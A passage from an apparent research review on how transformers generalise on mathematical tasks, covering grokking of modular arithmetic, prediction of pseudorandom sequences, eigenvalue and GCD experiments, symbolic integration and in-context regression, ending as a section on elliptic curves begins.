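In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the other 70%. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. This late, sudden generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

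The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents a number a as a point on a circle, k·a/113 of a full turn from the start, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding b rotates the point further, and 113 steps make exactly k full turns, so sums above 112 wrap round correctly. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the school identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. It then scores every possible answer c by

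cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 when c is right and lower otherwise.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

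To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output and measured the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

They also found that the rotation method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, well before test accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used during training, then cleared away the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked.

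### Multiplication as addition

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found a similar method in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For instance, 9 is 3² and 17 is 3⁵ modulo 113 (243 − 2 × 113 = 17), so their product is 3⁷, which is 40 modulo 113. Multiplying 9 by 17 directly gives 153, which is also 40 modulo 113.

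Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on this task use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. When Nguyen put the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out. In that order, 496 of the network's 512 hidden units each responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network had trained on 30% of the pairs and got all the others right.

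Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of runs with different random starts at 113. The evidence is less direct than for addition, because Nguyen describes the frequencies but doesn't remove them to see whether accuracy falls.

### Why another modulus doesn't fit

Both networks learned mathematical structure, but neither has an input for the modulus. The addition network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Its angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn. A user could enter 70 and 60 but could not specify that the network should add them modulo 97. The experiments with other primes used a separate network for each prime.

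This design is still common. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), each network learns one system, and the number of input symbols depends on that system's size. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) used the moduli 59, 97 and 113, again with 30% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Random hold-outs like these test only whether a network can fill in the rest of one table.

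A network that reads numbers digit by digit can be given longer numbers than it saw in training while the modulus stays the same. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) proves, for idealised training with unlimited computation, that the network generalises to these numbers if the modulus divides a suitable power of 10. For example, only the last two digits affect the result modulo 100, so extra digits at the front change nothing. Modulo 97, every digit matters, and the theory predicts difficulty with longer numbers.

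*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) gave the network the modulus as an input. The network computed a^b modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c from 1 to 100. Its best test accuracy was about 80%. During training, accuracy on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20% to 100%, which suggests that the network reused what it had learned about 23. A remainder modulo 69 follows from the remainders modulo 3 and 23, so a network could in principle handle 69 without training on it. But this network was trained on all 100 moduli, so the results can't show whether it would.

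### Predicting a sequence from its own past

Tao and colleagues did hold moduli out of training. They used linear congruential generators, which are simple recipes for producing numbers that look random. Each number comes from the one before it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c mod m

Here a is the multiplier, c the increment and m the modulus. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the next number is 5 + 3 = 8. After that comes 40 + 3 = 43, which is 11 modulo 16. The full sequence and its remainders are:

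| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Modulo 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Modulo 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The sequence then returns to 1 and repeats. The numbers look disordered, but they alternate between odd and even, and their remainders modulo 4 and modulo 8 repeat every 4 and 8 steps.

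The transformer receives only the sequence so far and has to predict the next number. It isn't given a, c or m, and its weights no longer change, so it has to infer what it needs from the sequence. This is called prediction from context.

An exact method for finding the modulus starts from the differences between neighbouring numbers. In the example these begin 7, 3, −1, −5, 7, and each is a times the previous one, modulo m. Therefore 7 × (−1) − 3² must be a multiple of m, and so must the same expression for any later three consecutive differences. The first three such values are −16, −16 and −32, whose greatest common divisor is 16. *Improving Classical Authentication with Quantum Communication* (2008) notes that five values are enough in practice, which takes eight numbers from the sequence. The other constants then follow from linear equations. This method works for any modulus, but the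 transformers learned a different method.

### New multipliers, same modulus

In the easier version of the task, the modulus stays the same and the test uses multipliers and increments that were not in the training data. With a modulus of 2048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head could solve it. Its accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

The table shows why. A network that has read eight numbers can look back eight places and find a number with the same remainder modulo 8. At position 8 it finds a 1, so the next number must be 1 or 9. In binary, it can copy the last three digits and only has to work out the first. In this sequence, numbers eight places apart always differ by 8, so the answer is 9. Each time the amount it has read doubles, the network can copy one more digit.

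The network's attention fits this explanation. At each position, it attended most strongly to the number 2ᵏ places back, with k as large as the history allowed. When Tao and colleagues blocked all but this strongest link, the network could still copy the low digits but no longer predict the high ones. Blocking all but the two strongest links improved the copying but didn't restore the high digits, so predicting them depends on many weaker links.

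For larger moduli, Tao and colleagues used two-layer transformers that read each number as a series of bytes, and trained a separate network for each power of two from 2¹⁶ to 2³². At 2³², only one of five runs reached and held 100% accuracy on sequences with new multipliers and increments. In the best runs, the number of earlier terms needed for 100% accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger needed about twice as many terms. The exact method needs about eight terms for a modulus of any size.

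### A new modulus

In the harder version, Tao and colleagues trained one network on many moduli and tested it on others. The network they studied most closely was trained on moduli up to 2457 and tested on 1800, 2048 and 2352. The multipliers and increments in the test were also new.

This version needs at least three layers. With fewer, accuracy fell sharply, even in wider networks. This version was also much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and the range of settings that worked shrank as the modulus grew.

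The network first learned to continue sequences that had already started to repeat, which only requires copying. Accuracy on the unseen modulus rose later, when the network began to predict sequences that don't repeat within the input. Tao and colleagues then trained one network only on sequences that repeat early and another only on sequences that don't. The first never generalised to the unseen modulus. The second, which couldn't use copying as a shortcut, did generalise, and without the usual delay.

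### How the network does it

A sequence's lowest digit repeats in any base that divides the modulus. The modulus 1800, for example, is 2³ × 3² × 5², and any number below 1800 is determined by its remainders on division by 8, 9 and 25. For 1234, these are 2, 1 and 9. In a sequence that takes every value before repeating, the remainders modulo 8, 9 and 25 repeat every 8, 9 and 25 steps respectively. A network that knows the modulus can therefore copy each remainder from 8, 9 or 25 steps earlier, but one that doesn't must first work out which remainders to use.

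Tao and colleagues describe the following procedure, in a four-layer network:

1. Attention heads in the first layer group the numbers by their remainders on division by small numbers such as 3, 4 and 14.
2. Another head in that layer attends to the largest numbers so far, which gives an estimate of the modulus. In a sequence modulo 2048 that doesn't repeat, the largest of 256 numbers is about 2040 on average.
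3. Later layers use this estimate to choose the remainders that suit the modulus, copy the low digits from earlier in the sequence, and predict the high ones.

One attention head in a later layer attended to earlier numbers at distances that depended on the modulus. These distances were multiples of 4 when the modulus was 2048, and multiples of 14 when it was 2352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7².

### Removing heads and swapping signals

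To test whether the network uses these heads, Tao and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its average value. They then measured accuracy separately for each digit, in the bases that suit each modulus.

| Head removed | Modulus | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Groups by remainder modulo 14 | 2352 | Lost the base-7 digits completely, while base-2 and base-3 digits got worse but stayed above chance |
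| Groups by remainder modulo 4 | 2048 | Lost all digits |
| Groups by remainder modulo 3 | 1800 | Much worse on base-3 digits, little change on base-2 and base-5 digits |
| Groups by remainder modulo 3 | 2048 | Little change, and slightly better on some digits |

The last row serves as a control because 2048 has no factor of 3, so the head that groups by threes should be unnecessary. The network did about as well without it. If removing any head damaged the network in general, the losses wouldn't match the factors of the modulus so closely.

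To test the network's estimate of the modulus, Tao and colleagues ran the network on a sequence with m = 1024 and recorded the output of the head that attends to the largest numbers. They then ran it on a sequence with m = 2048 and the same a, c and starting value, and replaced the same head's output with the recorded one. The network often predicted numbers below 1024 as a result. Swapping the output of other heads sometimes disrupted its predictions but never had this effect.

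About half the numbers in a full sequence modulo 2048 are below 1024 anyway, so the evidence is the change in pattern and the comparison with other heads. The test shows only that the head affects the size of the predictions, not that the network was correctly calculating modulo 1024.

### The unexplained step

The estimate is usually slightly wrong. For m = 2048, the head's output was most similar to the network's representation of 2033. The factors of 2033 are 19 and 107, which would be useless for calculating a sequence modulo 2048.

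Tao and colleagues suggest how the network might correct the error. It can copy the last five binary digits reliably, which suggests that the modulus is a multiple of 32. Dividing 2033 by 32 gives about 63.5, and rounding up to 64 gives 64 × 32 = 2048. They call this argument hypothetical and say it remains unclear how the network calculates the high digits. Their experiments support the estimate of the modulus, the choice of remainders and the copying, but their explanation of how the network turns this partial information into a complete answer is still a conjecture.

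### Inside the range or beyond it?

The moduli 1800, 2048 and 2352 are held-out values, so success on them doesn't show that the network could handle a modulus larger than any it had trained on.

The small network couldn't be given that test because it has one token for each number up to its limit, and a sequence modulo 3000 would contain numbers it has no token for. Tao and colleagues also trained a six-layer network that reads every number as two bytes, using 32,768 moduli between 1024 and 65,536. They tested it on moduli that are powers of 2, 3, 5 and 7, up to 2¹⁶ (65,536). That largest modulus is at the edge of the training range, and its sequences contain no number that needs a third byte.

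Some possible tests would be more informative than others:

| Network | Modulus | Place relative to training | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2048 | Held out, inside the range | None |
| Small | 3000 | Above the range | No tokens for 18% of the numbers |
| Six-layer | 65,536 | At the upper edge | None |
| Six-layer | 78,125 (5⁷) | Above the range | A third byte for 16% of the numbers |
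| Six-layer | 729 (3⁶) | Below the range | None |

A failure at modulus 3000 or 78,125 would be hard to interpret, because the numbers would also be in a form the network had never trained on. The modulus 729 avoids this problem. Its full sequences are also longer than the network's 512-number input, so the network couldn't succeed just by copying a repeated stretch.

The score for the six-layer network is also less demanding than the headline suggests. Tao and colleagues measured how many numbers the network needed to read before its accuracy reached 60%. This number grew roughly as m to a power between 0.24 and 0.33. The network did better when the base it read numbers in matched the modulus. With bytes, which are digits in base 2⁸, it did better on powers of 2. A second network that used base 3⁵ did better on powers of 3.

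The tests also leave out many moduli inside the range. Tao and colleagues tested only sequences that take every value before repeating, which requires a − 1 to be divisible by every prime factor of m. If no prime factor occurs twice, as in 2310 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, the only possible multiplier is 1, and the sequence just adds c each time. An interesting test therefore needs a modulus with a repeated prime factor. The test moduli in the paper have only the prime factors 2, 3, 5 and 7, which occur often as factors of the training moduli and for which the small network had specialised heads. A modulus such as 1922, which is 2 × 31², would be a harder test, though it lies inside the range.

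### Generators that hide their state

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators, which include the default generator in the Python library NumPy. These run a linear congruential generator internally, but output only some of its bits after shifting and mixing them. With modulus m = 2¹⁶ and 8-bit outputs, transformers trained on one type of generator were nearly perfect after reading 128 outputs. A single network trained on several types was over 90% accurate after reading 512. All the test sequences used multipliers and increments not seen in training.

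The number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m, reaching 512 at m = 2²⁰. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, so if the trend continued to m = 2¹²⁸, a network would need to read about nine billion billion outputs.

Tao and Barkeshli tested networks on moduli up to 2²², but every modulus they tested was also in training. Training on smaller moduli helped the networks learn larger ones. At 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch was only 4% accurate at the 640th output, while one that started from weights learned at 2¹⁸ and then trained mainly on sequences at 2²⁰ reached 97%. This is transfer with further training, which is easier than calculating with an unseen modulus. The network trained at 2¹⁸ could not have attempted 2²⁰ directly, because its vocabulary had no token for half of the possible outputs.

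There seems to be no published test of a sequence-predicting network on a modulus well outside its training range.

### Unseen operations without numbers

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed the difficulty of new symbols in a related task. They trained a transformer on groups, which are sets with an operation that obeys certain laws. Addition modulo n, for example, gives a group with n elements. Each sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "kb = i". The letters stood for different elements in every sequence, so the network had to infer the operation from the listed facts to complete a new fact.

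The training groups had between 3 and 10 elements. The network was also nearly perfect on three groups of 8 elements left out of training, even when the answer didn't appear among the earlier facts. Training had included two other groups of 8 elements, so the network had seen groups of this size before, though not with these operations.

The network couldn't place numbers on a circle as the addition network did, because the letters had no fixed meaning. One of its methods was to keep track of which letters belonged to the same group and use that to eliminate answers. In a group, multiplying p by two different elements never gives the same result, so if pb = g, then pe can't be g. Todd and colleagues then tried quasigroups, which obey this elimination law but not all the other group laws. Accuracy was at most 50% overall, but reached 100% on questions where elimination left only one answer.

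The network uses 16 letters as symbols, and the largest group it was trained on has 10 elements. Addition modulo 11 or 13 would therefore test it on groups larger than any in training without requiring new symbols, but the unseen groups in the paper all have 8 elements.

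## How does the choice of training data decide which regimes a network reaches?

Tao and colleagues' experiment with repeating sequences showed that the choice of training data can determine whether a network handles a new modulus. Charton examined this effect more closely in experiments with matrices and common divisors, which also showed that the best training data for a test does not have to resemble the test.

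### Eigenvalues of random matrices

An eigenvalue of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, because it triples (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A matrix is symmetric if swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. A symmetric n×n matrix has n eigenvalues, counting repeats, which together form its spectrum.

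The obvious way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw the entries on and above the diagonal independently, then mirror them below it. The result is called a Wigner matrix. As Wigner matrices get larger, the distribution of their eigenvalues approaches a semicircle centred on zero, so they hardly ever have an eigenvalue far from the rest.

Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of Wigner matrices with entries between −10 and 10, and counted answers within 2% as correct. The network scored 100% on new matrices of the same kind. When the entries were 1.1 times as spread out as in training, it scored 26%, and at 1.3 times it scored 2%. Multiplying a matrix by 1.3 multiplies its eigenvalues by 1.3, so the network hadn't learned a method that works at every scale. On matrices with the original spread but a different shape of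 spectrum, it scored 26% for Laplace spectra (which have a sharp peak at zero and more extreme values), 25% for Gaussian ones, 19% for uniform ones and 0% for all-positive ones.

Adding positive matrices to the training data raised the score on positive matrices to 99%, but left the scores on matrices with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace spectra between 20% and 23%. A network trained only on matrices with Laplace spectra scored at least 96% on all five kinds, including Wigner matrices, which it had not trained on.

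In the 2022 experiments, Charton compared seven kinds of spectrum. "Positive semicircle" and "positive Laplace" use the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum comes from multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose, which never gives a negative eigenvalue. These are the accuracies for 5×5 matrices, in per cent, with one column for each training spectrum and one row for each test spectrum:

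| Tested on | Semicircle (Wigner) | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Positive semicircle | Positive Laplace | Marchenko–Pastur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle (Wigner) | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
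| Positive Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Gaussian training even beat Wigner training on Wigner matrices. The Gaussian-trained network reached 99% on them after 2.4 million examples, while the Wigner-trained network needed 3.6 million. The gap was wider for 8×8 matrices, where after 36 million examples the Gaussian-trained network scored 100% on Wigner matrices and the Wigner-trained one scored less than 1%.

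### Does success on positive spectra rule out interpolation?

Charton argues that the 100% scores on positive matrices rule out interpolation between memorised examples, because the Gaussian and Laplace training sets contain almost no positive matrices. The number of positive examples doesn't support this very well. Each eigenvalue there is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a 5×5 matrix has only positive eigenvalues with probability 1/32. The Gaussian-trained network reached 99% on positive semicircle matrices after 2.1 million examples, about 66,000 of which were positive. For 8×8 matrices the share is only 0.4%, but that is still about 140,000 of 36 million examples.

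The test on positive matrices therefore changes how often each kind of matrix appears, but doesn't introduce a kind that was missing from training. The Wigner training data contained far fewer positive matrices, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues must have only positive numbers on its diagonal. A 5×5 Wigner matrix has a 1/32 chance of meeting that condition, and its other entries must meet further ones.

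A better argument against memorisation is that most test matrices have no close neighbour among the 2.1 million training examples, so the network can't be averaging the answers of remembered neighbours. A symmetric 5×5 matrix has 15 independent entries, and even a coarse grid with three values for each entry would contain 14 million matrices. However, this argument applies just as well to an in-distribution test. It also doesn't rule out that the network fitted a smooth approximation over the region its training data covered. Eigenvalues change gradually with the entries, which makes such an approximation easier to fit.

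The Marchenko–Pastur scores suggest that generalisation depends on the range of eigenvalues the training data covers. The average eigenvalue of an n×n Marchenko–Pastur matrix grows in proportion to n, while the spread of a Wigner spectrum grows only as √n. If the Gaussian and Laplace training spectra had the same spread as the Wigner ones, as in the 2021 tests, the average Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalue was √n standard deviations above zero, or 2.2 for 5×5 matrices and 3.2 for 10×10. The Gaussian-trained networks scored 99% at 5×5, 41% at 8×8 and 3% at 10×10. The Laplace-trained networks, whose training data contained more large eigenvalues, scored 100%, 97% and 74% at the same sizes.

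Extreme cases in the training data can't be the whole explanation, though. Charton tested this on matrix inversion, where the difficult cases have a high condition number (the ratio of the largest absolute eigenvalue to the smallest). Uniform spectra have the fewest such cases. The top tenth of uniform matrices have condition numbers above 39, while the top tenth of Laplace matrices have condition numbers above about 100. Yet networks trained on uniform matrices transferred about as well as those trained on Laplace matrices. The networks trained on uniform matrices scored 67% on Wigner matrices and 63% on Gaussian ones, and those trained on Laplace matrices scored 65% on both.

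### Three rules for the greatest common divisor

Charton's experiments with greatest common divisors (GCDs) show more exactly what a change of training data does, because simple rules describe nearly every answer. For networks trained on pairs drawn uniformly from 1 to a million, the rules are:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The network is right only for a short list of GCDs, which are products of primes that divide the base in which it reads numbers.
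3. For any other GCD, it gives the largest number on its list that divides the GCD.

In base 10, the network's list of answers is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. It gives the largest one that divides the GCD, so it answers 4 when the GCD is 36 and 10 when the GCD is 30. In base 11, the list contains only 1 and 11, and the network scored 61.8%, barely better than always answering 1. Base 420 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, so a number's last digits give much more information about its divisors. The network using base 420 scored 96.8%, although it was right for only 38 of the GCDs from 1 to 100.

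A bigger network didn't help. In base 30, one with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. Very long training did sometimes add to the list of GCDs a network could predict. In base 1000, a network got almost no pairs with a GCD of 3 right for 188 rounds of 300,000 examples. Within five more rounds it got 93% of them right, and it soon learned GCDs that are multiples of 3 as well.

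### Small numbers and large divisors

When pairs come uniformly from 1 to a million, the network almost never sees an easy problem such as the GCD of 6 and 9. Charton therefore drew the training numbers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. The test pairs still came from the uniform distribution. In a further experiment, he also made large GCDs more common, so that a GCD of k appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The table gives the accuracy on uniform pairs and the number of GCDs up to 100 that the network got right, for the best of several runs:

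| Base | Uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers, more large GCDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.7%, 13 | 97.6%, 48 | 94.3%, 65 |
| 11 | 61.8%, 2 | 97.4%, 43 | 94.5%, 57 |
| 420 | 96.8%, 38 | 98.1%, 59 | 96.4%, 88 |
| 1000 | 84.7%, 14 | 99.1%, 71 | 97.9%, 91 |

Training on fewer large numbers made the log-uniform networks better at handling them. Charton compares this to children learning small sums by heart before attempting larger ones, though the networks' mixture of easy and hard problems stays the same throughout training.

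The networks followed the same rules with a longer list, which now included small primes that don't divide the base. They still didn't learn Euclid's algorithm. The network for base 2401 got 73 GCDs right. It failed on every prime from 29 to 97, on some of their multiples, and on 49, 81 and 98. About one random pair in 1,400 has a GCD of 29, so the 300 million training examples included roughly 200,000 such pairs, yet the network still answered 1 for them.

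Making large GCDs more common lengthened the list again, but it lowered accuracy on uniform pairs because fewer training pairs had a GCD of 1. In base 2, the network no longer got any pairs with a GCD of 1 right, and its accuracy fell to 16.5%.

When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in the training data, a base-10 network scored 81%, 6% and 4% on uniform pairs in three successive evaluations, while the number of GCDs it got right stayed at 14 or 15. The network kept sorting pairs into the same groups, one of which contained the GCDs that share no factor with 10, such as 1, 3, 7 and 9. But its answer for that whole group changed from 1 in the first evaluation to mostly 19 in the second and 73 in the third.

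In the original training data, the smallest GCD in each group is also the most common, so it is the best guess for the whole group. The earlier networks answered 1 correctly because 1 was frequent, not because they could tell a GCD of 1 from a GCD of 3.

### Integration problems made forwards and backwards

For eigenvalues and GCDs, a program can calculate the answer to any question. Integration is harder, because many formulas have no integral that ordinary functions can express. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers to integrate formulas and used three ways of producing examples:

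- Forward generation writes a random formula and has a computer algebra program integrate it, discarding the formulas it can't solve.
- Backward generation writes a random formula and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the question and the original formula the answer.
- Generation by parts uses the identity ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G, to get new integrals from known ones.

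All three produce correct pairs for the same task, but a network trained on one kind could do badly on another. These are the accuracies in per cent, where a question counted as solved if any of the network's 50 best candidates was right:

| Trained on | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
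| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Forward and backward examples differ mainly in length. Forward questions average 19 tokens and their answers 50, while backward questions average 70 tokens and their answers 21. Lample and Charton explain that a network trained on backward examples learns that integrating a formula makes it shorter, a shortcut that fails on forward examples.

The high scores of the network trained on all three kinds may also overstate its ability. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) and *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) both point out that the generators produce training and test formulas that are far too similar, many differing only in their constants. Researchers have since built generators to produce more varied examples. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes one that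 starts with a formula whose coefficients are undecided, works through the standard integration algorithm, and then picks coefficients that make the integral possible.

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the published network that had trained on all three kinds. It could integrate 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴², for which it gave 8x⁴³. With random coefficients up to 100, its first answer was wrong for 45.5% of multiples of x⁴² and 28.2% of multiples of cosines, although that range covers 99.4% of the positive integers in the training data. When they added two powers of x that the network could integrate separately, it integrated the sum incorrectly 84.9% of the time.

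Accuracy also fell as formulas grew. The network was trained on formulas with up to 15 operations. Its first answer was wrong for 1.6% of new formulas with up to 15 operations, 10.7% of those with up to 20 and 59.2% of those with up to 35.

The integral of the constant −33 is −33x, but the network answered x² + x − (x + 16)², which simplifies to −31x − 256. The derivative of that answer is −31, which is close to −33, but the network didn't follow the rule for integrating constants. Welleck and colleagues suspect that even a huge training set contains too few examples of each type of problem for a network to identify the simple rule. Training on a mix of data from the three generators made the network good at all three kinds of random formula, but it didn't teach the network that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

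### Regression with tasks in a cone

These experiments change several things at once when they change the training data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varies only a single angle. Each task is a list of ten weights, w. The network reads up to 50 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of ten random numbers and y is their sum weighted by w, and then predicts y for the last x. As in the sequence experiments, the network's own weights stay fixed and it must work out w from the pairs.

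Every w has length 1, so it specifies a direction in ten-dimensional space. In training, all directions lie within an angle φ of a fixed central direction. They fill a narrow cone at φ = 15°, half of the space at 90°, and the whole space at 180°. The tests use directions at every angle from the central direction, including almost exactly opposite to it.

Networks trained with φ below about 120° did well only inside their cone, and the error grew outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low and nearly the same in every direction, including those left out of training. With random noise added to y, the change came at about 135°. The change came at the same angle for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers, and for tasks with fewer weights.

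The angle stays the same as the dimension changes, even though a cone of 120° contains 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The network therefore doesn't switch when training covers some fixed share of the possible tasks. Symmetry doesn't explain the angle either. Once φ passes 90°, the training data contains the opposite of every missing direction, and reversing the sign of every y turns one task into the other. A network that used this symmetry could succeed from 90°, but the networks in the study didn't fully succeed until about 120°.

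Failing outside the cone is a sensible result of training. Seven pairs can't determine ten weights, so it helps to know that w must lie near the centre. For short lists of pairs, networks trained on cones of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method for such problems. Those trained above the threshold performed about as well as least squares. Goddard and colleagues also show that the ideal predictor for the training data would never estimate a w outside the cone. A network therefore does well outside the cone only because training didn't produce that ideal predictor.

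The number of different tasks matters as well as their spread. In a set of 480 networks trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, the networks trained on few tasks learned only those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cone could solve new tasks inside that cone, and networks trained on many tasks from a wide cone could solve tasks in any direction.

### Wider coverage or costlier shortcuts?

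Varied training data could help because it leaves fewer test cases far from any training example. It could also put narrow solutions at a disadvantage, since a method that works for only a few tasks must store more or make more mistakes as the number of tasks grows. Widening the cone of training tasks does both, because it brings those tasks closer to the missing directions and makes knowledge of the cone less useful.

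Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analyse a simplified one-layer transformer whose training tasks come from a few low-dimensional spaces. They prove that it can solve any task that is a combination of the training directions, even one with zero probability in training, but makes errors on tasks that need a new direction. This result can't explain the 120° threshold by itself, because even a 15° cone contains ten independent directions, which can be combined to give every direction. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the simplified transformer can weight some directions more than others but can't restrict its answers to a cone, so it can't learn a narrow solution.

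Several studies favour the explanation based on the resources each solution requires. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the two competing solutions as a memorising predictor, which covers only the tasks in its training data, and a generalising one, which covers every task the source could produce. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tracked this competition during training on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

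With few chains, the network memorised them. Above a certain number, it learned a general method before it could memorise the chains, and this took about the same time however many chains were added. With a moderate number of chains, the network later switched to memorising, but the more chains there were, the later it switched. Above a second threshold, it kept the general method, apparently because it couldn't store the chains reliably. The test used new chains from the same distribution as the training chains, so these results show the effect of the number of tasks but not of their spread.

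*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) predicts when each solution appears for a simpler task, in which each topic has its own fixed probabilities for the symbols. The general solution estimates these probabilities by counting the symbols seen so far. If "a" makes up 3 of the first 10 symbols and there are 5 possible symbols, its estimated probability is (3 + 1)/(10 + 5), or about 27%. Networks learned this solution early and specialised in their training topics only after the number of training tokens exceeded the number of parameters that define the source. Adding topics increases the number of these parameters and so delays specialisation, but more training on the same topics leads to it.

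*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares rules by minimum description length, adding the length of each rule to the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. A shortcut that is never wrong in training, like the one for points on rings, needs no corrections, so its description stays shorter.

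An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it adds variety without adding anything that resembles the test cases. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this with rules in which tokens fill particular roles. In its most biased training sets, each token always had the same role, and the test reversed the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with larger vocabularies succeeded. No reversed case appeared in training, so the larger vocabularies can't have helped by covering the reversed cases.

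*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified training procedure. Two lengths were equal in every training sequence, so a shortcut based on position always gave the right answer. The lengths were unequal in the test. The transformer did not rely on the shortcut if the training data was varied enough in other ways. Varied data can therefore help a network generalise to cases missing from its training data, at least in tasks that mostly involve finding and copying symbols.

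Nobody has tested the two explanations for the eigenvalue results separately. Training on Gaussian spectra exposed Charton's networks to tens of thousands of positive matrices, but it also penalised any method that works only for semicircle-shaped spectra. A fairly simple test would be to remove every matrix with fewer than two negative eigenvalues, about 19% of the total, from the 5×5 training set. If a network trained on the rest still predicted the eigenvalues of positive matrices, its success couldn't be due to having seen positive matrices, or matrices with a single negative eigenvalue, in training.

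## Do predictions hold on larger cases when no simple formula is known?

A program can compute the greatest common divisor of any two numbers, so Charton could choose both the training data and the tests. For some quantities in number theory and topology, researchers have worked out only some cases, mostly small or simple ones. A network would be most useful on the remaining cases, but its answers there are also the hardest to check.

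### Elliptic curves and their rank

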